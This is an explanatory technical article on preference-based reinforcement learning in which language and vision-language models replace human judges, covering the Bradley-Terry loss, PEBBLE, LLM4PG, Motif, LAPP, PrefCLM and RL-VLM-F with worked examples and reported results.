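# Preference Labels from Language and Vision-Language Models in Reinforcement Learning

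## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, where a programmer writes a formula that scores everything the agent does. At first people made the judgements, but researchers now also get them from language models, which compare written accounts of what the agent did, and from vision-language models, which compare pictures of what it did.

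### A robot arm and a drawer

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) describes 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, one of which is to pull open a drawer. At each step the agent (the program that controls the arm) receives the state of the scene as 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the handle. It responds with an action, which specifies how far to move the gripper along each of three axes and how hard to squeeze. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that attempt. After every action the simulator returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less.

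Somebody has to write the formula behind the reward. For the drawer it has two parts:

$$R = 5\,(L_{\text{handle}} + L_{\text{gripper}})$$

The first part equals 1 when the handle is within 0.02 of its target position, in the simulator's units, and falls smoothly as the distance grows. The second equals 1 when the gripper is within 0.01 of the handle, with horizontal errors counting three times as much as vertical ones. These numbers are all design choices, and so is the equal weighting of the two parts. Under that weighting, an arm that rests its gripper on the handle and never pulls still receives at least half the maximum reward at every step. The formula also depends on privileged state, meaning exact positions that are available in the simulator but that a real robot's camera would not supply.

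A simpler reward would be 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards like this are easy to write, but they often give too little signal for training, as Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) point out in *PEBBLE*. An arm that starts by moving at random will rarely open the drawer, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

Meta-World's history shows how slow it is to write reward functions by hand, even for specialists. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Meta-World+* that the designers first wrote one main reward function and trimmed it to fit the other tasks. On some tasks, policies trained on the trimmed version never reached a high success rate. The designers therefore wrote 50 mostly separate functions, adding terms until PPO, a standard training algorithm, could learn from them. PPO then reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

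An agent can score highly on a hand-written reward without behaving as intended. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker trained on its benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When trained instead on 200 comparisons from a person, it learned to walk on both legs.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Someone who could never write the drawer formula can still watch two short clips and tell which arm is doing better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the modern version of the method on that ability. Others had already trained agents from comparisons, but on small problems or with features that a programmer had coded by hand. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. The method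 is a loop:

1. The current policy acts, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts out two segments and shows them to a judge. A segment is a piece of a trajectory: one or two seconds of video in these experiments, a single image in some later ones. The judge is whoever or whatever compares them, and the answer becomes a preference label.
3. The program fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each step a number, to all the labels so far.
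4. The policy trains on those numbers as if the simulator had supplied them, and the loop starts again.

Collecting labels throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

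Step 3 needs a link between rewards on single steps and a verdict on a whole segment. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, supplies it. Add up the predicted rewards over segment A to get $R_A$, do the same for B, and the probability that the judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A label is a pair of numbers $(y_A, y_B)$, which is (1, 0) if A is better, (0, 1) if B is better and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels:

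$$\text{loss} = -\,y_A \log P(A \succ B) \;-\; y_B \log P(B \succ A)$$

Suppose A shows the gripper hooking the handle and B shows it hovering nearby, and the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the label favours A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if it favours B. A tie label gives the average of the two, 0.77. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the totals are equal, so tie labels pull the totals together.

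The same arithmetic shows why wrong labels do so much damage. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability minus $y_A$. Here the correct label widens the gap with a strength of 0.31, while the reversed label narrows it with a strength of 0.69. The imbalance grows with the model's confidence. At a gap of 4, the loss is 0.02 for a correct label and 4.02 for a reversed one. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability from falling below 0.05 and limits the loss from any single label to about 3.

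The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves this difference unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned reward to an average of zero before training the policy on it.

Judges sometimes abstain because they see no difference or cannot tell. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as (0.5, 0.5) and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as the judge and trains on its "equal" answers as ties. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model and discards every pair on which the model reports no difference.

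To measure how well the method works, researchers often replace the person with a scripted judge, a program that adds up the simulator's true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. It labels segments instantly, and the experimenter can score the finished policy on the same true reward. But it needs the reward formula that the method is supposed to make unnecessary, so it is useful mainly as a reference. On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels to nearly match the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Depending on the task, a human label ranged from half as useful as a scripted label to equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did better, apparently because the researchers told people to favour clips in which it stood upright.

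### PEBBLE

Many later systems, including several with models as judges, use PEBBLE, the algorithm that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021. PEBBLE keeps the same loop and makes better use of each label.

PEBBLE starts with exploration, before anyone labels anything. A new policy moves at random, which gives a judge little basis for preferring one clip to another. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE therefore rewards the agent only for novelty, measured as the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in its memory. The arm spreads its movements across the table, so when the judge compares the first clips, there is a fair chance that one shows something the other does not.

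Labelling then proceeds in batches. For drawer opening, the program sent the judge 128 pairs of ten-step segments every 4,800 steps. PEBBLE fits an ensemble of three reward models to the labels instead of one, which makes the learned reward more stable. Disagreement among the three can also help pick the next pairs to label.

PEBBLE's biggest change is in how the policy learns. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the newest policy's experience and then discard it. That is wasteful, but it is safe when the reward keeps changing. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. But each stored step carries the reward that the model gave it at the time. Suppose the arm tugged the handle early on, and an untrained reward model scored that step at 0.1. A later model, trained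 on more labels, would score the same step at 0.6. If the 0.1 stays in the buffer, the policy trains on a mixture of old and new rewards for the same behaviour. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer after each update of the reward model. When Lee and colleagues tested this on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 labels, relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploration before labelling improved it further.

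On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels from a scripted judge matched SAC trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its counterpart trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but with more labels. The budget was 2,500 to 10,000 labels for four of the tasks, 25,000 for Sweep Into (pushing a cube into a hole), and 50,000 for Drawer Open.

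Those labels were all correct, which makes the method look better than it would with imperfect labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave the scripted judge some human failings. One version flipped 10% of its answers, another chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a third gave more weight to the end of each segment. A fourth skipped pairs in which both segments were poor, and a fifth called close pairs a tie. PEBBLE performed well with skipped pairs and ties, and on the four-legged walking task it did even better with these judges than with one that always named the true winner. Wrong answers often reduced its performance sharply. A judge that abstains when it is unsure may therefore be more useful than one that always picks a winner.

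Even correct labels don't determine the reward at each step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that the loss depends only on a segment's total reward, so many different step-by-step rewards fit the same label. A total of 1.2 over ten steps could mean 0.12 on each step, or 1.2 on the step where the gripper caught the handle and zero on the others, but the policy trains on the individual rewards. Deciding how much each step contributed to the total is the credit assignment problem. According to Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, methods that ignore this problem need more data and learn worse rewards.

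Shorter segments reduce the ambiguity but show the judge less. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a likely trade-off in which longer segments make credit harder to assign but cover more complex combinations of events. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. PEBBLE also learned better from longer segments than from single steps.

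### Putting a model in the person's place

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and whole experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. At the same pace, a PEBBLE budget of 25,000 labels for one manipulation task would take one person between 21 and 35 hours. Each comparison carries little information, so the number of labels is hard to reduce. The person must also be available during training, because the questions depend on what the policy has just learned to do. Shen and colleagues note that few people know a specialised task well, and that complicated constraints make even those people's judgements more error-prone.

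Replacing the person with a model changes step 2 of the loop and can leave the other steps unchanged. Wang and colleagues use PEBBLE as the underlying algorithm, and their test tasks include opening a drawer. Their program sends a vision-language model two images and a sentence describing the goal, and the model answers that the first image is better, that the second is better, or that there is no discernible difference. Shen and colleagues instead have a language model compare text summaries of two trajectories through a small grid world. The Bradley-Terry formula and the core of the loss stay the same. The person writes a description of the task instead of comparing thousands of pairs.

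Labels from these models can be wrong. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language models as powerful but fallible judges whose answers take a non-negligible amount of computation, and reports that they often abstain when two clips look alike. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that even labels of human-expert quality would not solve credit assignment or the problem of early pairs in which both behaviours are equally poor.

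Segments may also need to be converted from the form the simulator stores before a language or vision-language model can judge them. A reward model can train directly on joint angles and coordinates, but a language model needs them described in text, and a vision-language model needs images that show the difference between the segments.

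## Describing trajectories in text for a language model to compare

To have a language model compare two trajectories, a program first converts their stored states into text. It then adds a statement of the task and its constraints, prompts the model to choose the better trajectory, extracts the choice from the reply, and trains the reward model on the resulting label. Most of the difficulty is in converting the states into text, because the language model has no other information about the trajectories.

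### A key, a door and a strip of lava

LLM4PG, the system that Shen and colleagues built, is small enough to follow from end to end. They tested it in MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds where rewards are rare. In the Unlock task the agent must pick up a key and open a door with it before time runs out. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid in front of it, and it can turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them and open doors. MiniGrid's own reward is zero for a failure. For a success it is

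$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

so an agent that opens the door quickly earns nearly 1, and one that opens it at the last moment earns 0.1.

The part of LLM4PG that writes the descriptions is the interpreter. Shen and colleagues allow for a multimodal model in this role, but they used fixed rules. The rules reduce a whole trajectory to whether the agent reached the goal, how many steps it took, a few key events, and anything that bears on an added constraint. In Unlock the key event is dropping the key. Here is an invented pair in the same style:

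> Trajectory 0: The agent picked up the key and opened the door. It needed 180 steps and never dropped the key.
>
> Trajectory 1: The agent picked up the key and opened the door. It needed 210 steps and dropped the key 3 times.

The prompt contains the two trajectories and an explanation that the agent has to fetch the key before it can get through the door, and that fewer steps are better. The language model has to answer 0 if the first trajectory is better, 1 if the second is, and 2 if they are equal, in a fixed format that a program can read. For this pair the answer should be 0, which the program stores as the label (1, 0). It stores an answer of 2 as the tie label (0.5, 0.5).

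If the person adds one sentence to the prompt saying that the agent should drop the key exactly three times, and the closer to three the better, the descriptions stay the same, but the answer should now be 1 and the label (0, 1). Shen and colleagues also ran this experiment.

Their judges were Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen-max, two general-purpose language models. The reward model is a two-layer network, and its loss has an extra term:

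$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\,(r_1^2 + r_2^2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the predicted rewards for the two trajectories, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy alone keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows, so a network that already ranks every pair correctly can still lower its loss by inflating its outputs. With the penalty, the combined loss is lowest at a finite gap. For a single pair with a clear winner, that gap is about 1.6 if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and about 3.4 if $\lambda$ is 0.01. The penalty also fixes the overall level of the reward, which comparisons don't determine, because the sum of squares for any given gap is smallest when the two rewards are equal and opposite.

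In LLM4PG, Shen and colleagues collected the labels, trained the reward model, and only then trained a policy with PPO, rather than repeating the loop of acting, labelling and retraining. The reward model scores each episode once, at its end, and that score replaces MiniGrid's reward.

In Unlock, training converged at around 50,000 steps with the learned reward and took more than twice as long with the original one. With the three-drops sentence added, the agents learned to drop the key about three times per episode and earned about as much reward as unconstrained agents. Shen and colleagues compared the three-drops agents with agents trained by Lagrange PPO, a version of PPO that subtracts a weighted penalty for breaking a constraint. The penalty here was the squared difference between the number of drops and three. Lagrange PPO did slightly worse at every penalty weight they tried.

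In the second task, LavaGapS7, a strip of lava with a single gap separates the agent from the exit. Agents trained on the original reward improved slowly and never fully learned the task. Agents trained on a hand-shaped reward, which penalized failed agents for the steps they had used, could do even worse. Agents trained with LLM4PG did better than both groups.

### What the interpreter had already decided

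In Unlock, the reward model received only success or failure, the number of steps, and the number of times the agent dropped the key. In the lava task, it received success, steps, falls into the lava, and whether the agent got across. The language model contributed only a ranking of these few numbers, which the person who wrote the interpreter had already chosen. For Unlock, a programmer could quickly write the ranking, putting success first and then fewer steps.

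The experiment needed a hand-written formula over the same inputs as a baseline. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the language model and how much from the summary. Shen and colleagues also do not report how often the labels were right.

The lava task gives the strongest reason to credit the summary. MiniGrid gives zero reward both to an agent that falls into the lava and to one that crosses it but then runs out of time. The reward model could distinguish the two because one of its four inputs, a halfway mark added by a person, recorded the crossing.

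The hand-shaped reward had no halfway mark, and it penalized a long attempt more than a quick death. An agent that walked into the lava on its fifth step lost 5 points, while an agent that searched for the gap until time ran out lost a point for every step. This probably explains why the shaped reward could do worse than the original, and it means that beating the shaped reward is only weak evidence that the language model's labels are good.

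In Unlock, an agent can fail only by running out of time, so all failed episodes have the same success flag and step count and differ only in the number of drops. The reward model therefore can't distinguish an agent that never found the key from one that carried it all the way to the door and ran out of time. The judge might have distinguished them if the text had mentioned the key, but the reward model still couldn't have learned the difference from its inputs.

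The three-drops experiment is better evidence. One sentence of ordinary English changed what the policy learned, and nobody had to write a penalty formula or tune its weight. But it worked because the interpreter already counted drops. If the instruction had been to avoid bumping into walls, neither the descriptions nor the reward model's inputs would have contained anything about walls.

### Messages from a game

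Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) avoided writing an interpreter for *Motif* by choosing NetHack, a game that already describes some events in text. The player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. The game prints a short message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, for example when the player kills a monster, starves or bumps into a wall. Its designers wrote these messages for human players, not for the experiment.

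To collect messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained an existing agent that learns to maximise the game score for a billion steps, saving 100 episodes every 100 million steps. They repeated this ten times, then had the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 compare pairs of messages. They prompted it to write a short summary of its NetHack knowledge and analyse both messages before choosing the first, the second or neither.

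A program searched each reply for a valid answer. If it found none, it queried the model again, and it discarded the pair after a second failure. In roughly 5% to 10% of pairs, the two messages were identical, and the program recorded "neither" without calling the model.

The loss for "neither" is the negative logarithm of $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the first message is preferred. This equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P)$, the loss for a tie label of (0.5, 0.5). So Motif and LLM4PG train on abstentions in the same way, although their formulas look different.

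Before using the learned reward, Klissarov and colleagues set it to zero wherever it fell below a threshold, to remove small values that mostly reflect noisy labels. They also divided it by a power of the number of times the same message had appeared in the episode. If the exponent is 1, the fifth appearance of a message earns a fifth of its full reward, so the agent gains little by triggering the same event repeatedly.

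Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. In two tasks that gave a reward only when the agent reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task reward never succeeded, even with a standard novelty bonus. Motif made substantial progress on both. In the hardest task, finding a character called the Oracle more than five levels down, Motif succeeded about 30% of the time when the two rewards were combined. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than agents with the novelty bonus but had a lower final success rate.

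These results are much better evidence for a language model's judgement than the MiniGrid ones. Nobody had listed which events in NetHack are good, so Llama 2 had to judge them from what it had read about the game. The score still influenced the results indirectly, because the agents that produced the messages had trained on it. The method also needs an environment that describes events in text, whereas a robot simulator produces only numbers.

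### Giving the model the numbers

The simplest way to describe a robot's trajectory is to paste its numbers into the prompt. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this for robot manipulation tasks, writing the states as numerical arrays. Its system, RL-SaLLM-F, has a language model compare two trajectories in this form and also generate trajectories of its own.

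In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) used numerical records to train four-legged robots and pairs of robot hands. For walking on flat ground, the text lists the commanded velocity, the body's actual linear and angular velocity, height and tilt, and which feet are touching the ground. They chose numbers over video because the multimodal models of the time were slow and expensive and missed fine detail in moving images. People still had to select the variables, which they list as a limitation because too many make the prompt expensive and may confuse the model, while too few leave out information it needs.

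Each LAPP query contains five pairs of trajectories, which saves repeating the instructions. GPT-4o mini can label either trajectory as better, or label the two as equal or incomparable, but the prompt discourages the last two labels. The prompt also instructs the model to adapt its criteria as training progresses, giving more weight to standing up at first and to gait quality later. A full training run cost $2.50 to $3, compared with $40 to $50 using the larger GPT-4o.

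LAPP keeps the hand-written reward and adds the learned one to it:

$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{preference}} + r_{\text{environment}}$$

The weight $\beta$ was 1 in every task except a backflip, where it was 50. No robot therefore had to learn to walk from the labels alone. PPO trained on the environment reward alone is a fair baseline because everything else was the same. Adding the preference reward raised success from 92% to 99% in a task with a kettle and a cup, from 91% to 97% in passing a ball between two hands, and from 96% to 99% in turning a cup.

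Written instructions also changed how the robot moved. With no preference reward, it took 2.78 steps per second. With LAPP, it took 4.54 when the prompt asked for quick steps and 1.67 when it asked for slow ones. The corresponding rates for Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the reward function as code, were 3.06 and 2.38. LAPP also trained the robot to do a 360° backflip, while PPO and Eureka averaged maximum rotations of 49° and 53°. All three methods had the same training aids, including practice at jumping, random starts in mid-air and a lighter robot during training.

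*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested LAPP without the environment reward and found that its labels alone did not produce a useful walking policy. The paper also tested label accuracy by having GPT-5-mini judge 100 pairs and comparing its labels with those from an expert's full reward function. GPT-5-mini got 68% right with LAPP's prompt and 63% with a simpler prompt that asked for one overall verdict, but 100 pairs are too few to tell which prompt is more accurate.

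An error rate of 32% is far above the 7.5% that LAPP's training allows for. Jian and colleagues assumed that 15% of the answers are random, and half of those would be wrong. Some of the difference may arise because the expert's reward includes terms, such as joint torque, that LAPP's flat-ground text leaves out, so the judge cannot take them into account.

Chen and colleagues got better labels by splitting the question into three. They used separate prompts to ask the model which trajectory follows the commanded velocity more closely, which is more stable and which is smoother, and took the majority answer over several queries. Accuracy was 88% for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When a single prompt asked for all three rankings at once, accuracy fell to 67% for both velocity and stability but stayed at 98% for smoothness. The 63% accuracy for an overall verdict isn't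 strictly comparable, because it was measured against the whole expert reward, while each of these figures was measured against the matching part of that reward.

The reward model has a separate output for each question, and the reward is a weighted sum of the three outputs. Policies trained without any environment reward matched or beat policies trained on the expert's reward on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles. A person still picks the criteria and sets their weights (1.5 for velocity, 1 for stability, and 0.1 or 0.25 for smoothness, depending on the terrain), so the trade-off between speed and stability no longer depends on the language model.

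Even so, the judge was wrong about velocity in 12% of pairs. Judging velocity requires subtracting the actual velocity from the commanded one at each step and comparing the totals, which a few lines of code would do without error.

### A test of counting

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) ran a labelling test that relied almost entirely on counting. In their Darkroom task, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns one point for each step it spends on a goal square. Each description is the full list of squares the agent visited, and the prompt specifies the goal. If both agents reach the goal, the better trajectory is the one with more points. If only one reaches it, that agent's trajectory is better. If neither does, the prompt suggests choosing the trajectory more likely to score later, for example because it finished closer to the goal.

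Dong and colleagues tried four open models: the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and a 7-billion-parameter version for mathematics. All four labelled poorly, mainly because they miscounted the visits to the goal, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for them. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 randomly chosen pairs correctly, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its use of tools. In a sample reply comparing two 100-step trajectories, ChatGPT writes a short Python program, finds 68 visits in one and 71 in the other, and picks the one with 71.

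This comparison changed both the model and the tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the code. GPT-4.1 might have counted better than Qwen2.5 even without it. The Qwen2.5 models also date from 2024, and newer models may well be able to count 71 visits unaided. But there is little reason to rely on that, since a wrong count gives a wrong label. This is most likely when the trajectories are long and nearly equal, like the pair in the sample reply.

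In Darkroom, a language model is also unnecessary for some comparisons. Once a program has counted the visits, the rule in the prompt determines the preference in every pair where an agent reached the goal. The program can apply that rule itself as a scripted judge, so sending its counts to a language model only adds computation and a chance of error.

### Having the model write the scoring code

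A language model can also write a program that does all the scoring, so that the model never reads a trajectory. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4o a one-sentence task description and an outline of the simulator as Python classes. The outline lists the available quantities, such as a walking robot's torso height, uprightness and speed, with a comment on each. The model uses this information to write a function that takes a whole segment and returns a score. The prompt requires the function to assess both the individual steps and the pattern over the whole segment. If the code crashes, *PrefCLM* sends the error message back to the model for a repair.

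Ten separate calls to the model produce ten functions, which differ in what they measure and how they weight it. One function for the walker adds points for keeping a steady height and using small actions, while another subtracts 100 points if the robot ends up on the ground. Once the functions are written, labeling needs no further calls to the model, which matters when a task like Drawer Open uses 5,000 labels. A person still writes the outline but has less influence than in LLM4PG, because the outline lists available quantities and the model selects which ones to use.

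PrefCLM turns ten pairs of scores into one label using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. For each function, it rescales the two scores to add up to 1. It then assigns some belief to "can't tell", at most 0.3 and less when the scores are far apart, and divides the rest between the segments in proportion to their scores. Finally, it multiplies the beliefs across functions, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what remains.

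The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose two functions narrowly favour segment A, by 0.52 to 0.48, and a third strongly favours segment B, by 0.9 to 0.1. A majority vote picks A, but the combined belief is about 84% for B because the third function's strong preference outweighs the two weak ones. In the experiments, this method trained better policies than voting did. Performance also improved as the number of functions rose from one to three to ten, but hardly changed from ten to twenty.

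The rescaling step, however, divides each score by the sum of the two, which makes sense only when both are positive. Suppose the function that penalises falls scores a fallen walker at −98 and a standing one at 2. The formula then gives the fallen walker 1.02 and the standing one −0.02, which reverses their order unless the code shifts the scores first. A mistake in a scoring function repeats on every pair it affects, but a person can find it by reading the function, which is easier than checking thousands of separate replies.

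Wang and colleagues tested PrefCLM with PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks and three Meta-World tasks. On most of them it performed about as well as a scripted judge, and on Button Press and Door Unlock it did better. It did not achieve higher returns than the scripted judge on the locomotion tasks, but the simulated cheetah it trained ran on both legs, while the one trained with the scripted judge hopped on its back leg. On Quadruped and Drawer Open, which were harder, performance improved noticeably when an expert labelled 15 pairs in advance and the program kept only the functions that mostly agreed with the expert.

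Code also makes the standard easy to change. In one study, ten people watched a robot arm that spoon-feeds a seated person, and commented on its behaviour. A participant might say that the spoon's path was too direct. The language models revised their functions based on the comments, and the program rescored all the stored segments to produce new labels. Participants rated the resulting behaviour higher than that of the original policy, and higher than that of a version in which only one model wrote and revised the function.

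### Writing a description that works

Together these experiments support a practical rule: compute in code whatever can be counted, and leave to the language model only what takes judgement. Opening a drawer in Meta-World is a good example. A pair of ten-step segments contains 780 numbers, 39 for each step. Pasting them all in would leave the model to work out distances between points in three dimensions before it could even start to compare. A short program can do that part and produce something like this:

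> Segment A: The handle moved 0.03 towards its target. The gripper held the handle for 6 of 10 steps and slipped off twice.
>
> Segment B: The handle did not move. The gripper approached smoothly and stopped 0.01 from the handle.

Whether a clumsy pull is better than a careful approach may depend on the prompt's instructions about damaging the drawer. But if only the distance the handle moved matters, the program can label the pair without the language model.

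The description should include what could go wrong as well as what counts as success. A summary that gave only the handle's final position would leave out the slips, so an instruction about gentle handling could not affect the labels. When several qualities matter, Chen and colleagues' results suggest asking the model about each one separately.

The reward model needs access to the same facts as the judge. If the labels depend on slips and the reward model receives only the handle's position, those labels will act as noise in its training. Some facts can be seen only across multiple time steps. Jian and colleagues found that a reward model given one time step at a time could not learn to control the robot's stepping rate, so they gave it the last eight.

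A small set of human labels can test a description before training starts. One person watches perhaps 15 pairs of trajectories, the number Wang and colleagues used to screen their scoring functions, and labels them. A second person labels the same pairs from the text alone. If the two often disagree, the text is probably missing information, and a stronger language model won't be able to recover it.

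All of this relies on privileged state. A robot with only a camera would first have to estimate the positions of the handle and the gripper from its images.

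## Showing images to a vision-language model

A vision-language model can compare two pictures of a drawer without anyone measuring how far open it is. RL-VLM-F, from Wang and colleagues, relies on this. For each new task, a person writes only a phrase such as "to open the drawer". Several later systems reuse its prompts or its approach of comparing single images in pairs.

### From two pictures to a label

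RL-VLM-F runs PEBBLE's loop with a vision-language model as the judge. While the policy acts, the program saves pictures of the scene in a separate image buffer. In the drawer task, it samples 40 random pairs of pictures from this buffer every 4,000 steps. The two pictures in a pair can come from different episodes and stages of training.

Each segment is a single image, so a label applies to one state and the credit assignment problem disappears.

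The program sends the model two prompts for each pair of images. The analysis prompt contains both images and three questions: what is in the first, what is in the second, and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The model answers in prose. The labelling prompt contains the questions and the model's answers, but no images. The model is to reply 0 if the first image achieves the goal better, 1 if the second does, and −1 if the answers are inconclusive or there is no difference. A language model could handle this text-only prompt, but Wang and colleagues used the same vision-language model for both.

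In an invented example, the green drawer is shut in the first image and open by a few centimetres in the second. The model might reply to the analysis prompt that image 1 shows a closed drawer, image 2 shows the same drawer slightly open, and image 2 is closer to the goal. Given that text, it should answer the labelling prompt with 1, which corresponds to the label (0, 1).

If both pictures had shown a closed drawer, the right answer would have been −1, and the program would have discarded the pair.

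The reward model takes the image as its input. In the drawer task, it is an ensemble of three small convolutional networks, with a tanh function that keeps each output between −1 and 1. Each segment is a single image, so the predicted rewards of two segments differ by at most 2. This keeps the predicted probability that one segment is preferred between 0.12 and 0.88, and limits the loss from a wrong label to 2.13. Christiano and colleagues achieved a similar effect by allowing for random answers.

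The rest of the loop, including the relabelling of the replay buffer and the use of SAC for the policy, is the same as in PEBBLE. The prompts stay the same for every task, apart from the goal phrase. The number of pairs varies:

| Task | Pairs per round | Steps between rounds | Maximum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| CartPole | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
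| Straighten Rope, Pass Water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Fold Cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

Gemini-Pro, a Google model, judged every task except Fold Cloth, where it did poorly. Wang and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task, and a usage quota limited them to 500 pairs.

### Results on seven tasks

Three of the tasks come from Meta-World: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal, and sweeping a cube into a hole. A fourth, CartPole, is the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The other three involve materials that change shape, and the agent has to fold a cloth diagonally, straighten a rope, or move a glass of water to a target without spilling much. Images are clearly better than text for these three because the state of a crumpled cloth, for example, is hard to describe accurately.

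Wang and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F with four alternatives that also need only a sentence and the agent's images. They changed only the reward between methods and ran each method with five random seeds. The first alternative used scores from the same vision-language model instead of comparisons. The second and third used rewards from CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that measure how well an image matches a caption. The fourth was RoboCLIP, which matches a video to a sentence. They ran it only on the Meta-World tasks. RL-VLM-F did better than all of them on every task.

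It also matched or beat PEBBLE with a scripted judge on six of the seven tasks, Fold Cloth being the exception. It did better than the scripted judge on Sweep Into. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-written reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do to push it into a hole. The vision-language model's goal phrase was only to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole.

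The model made labeling mistakes on every task, even where the results matched the scripted judge's, but its labels were good enough to train on. The drawer result may be fragile, because the method ended at 34% success when Wu and colleagues reran it with a different model.

### Asking for a score instead of a comparison

Wang and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler method in which they showed the model a single image and asked it for a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the goal has been achieved. They then trained a reward model to predict these scores by minimising the squared error.

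On the drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero, even along an expert trajectory in which the drawer opens fully. According to Wang and colleagues, this is probably because the vision-language model scored most training images at 0. If 98 of 100 images score 0 and the other two score 0.5, a network that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.005, so learning to distinguish the other two would barely reduce the error.

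Early in training, nearly every picture shows a closed drawer, so most of those zeros are correct. Comparisons work better on such pictures. When both drawers are closed, the program drops the pair, whereas the scoring method adds another 0 to the training data for each closed drawer. A drawer that is open by a centimetre can also be preferred to a closed one, even if both would score 0 on their own. The prompt may be part of the problem, though, because it defined only the top of the scale. A prompt that gave 0.5 to a half-open drawer might have worked better.

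CLIP and similar models give a score without generating any text. They convert the image into a vector $u$ and the sentence into a vector $v$, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

A vision-language model can score how well an image of the agent matches a text description of the task. Using that score as the reward requires no preference labels and no separately trained reward model. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train a simulated humanoid to do things like kneel.

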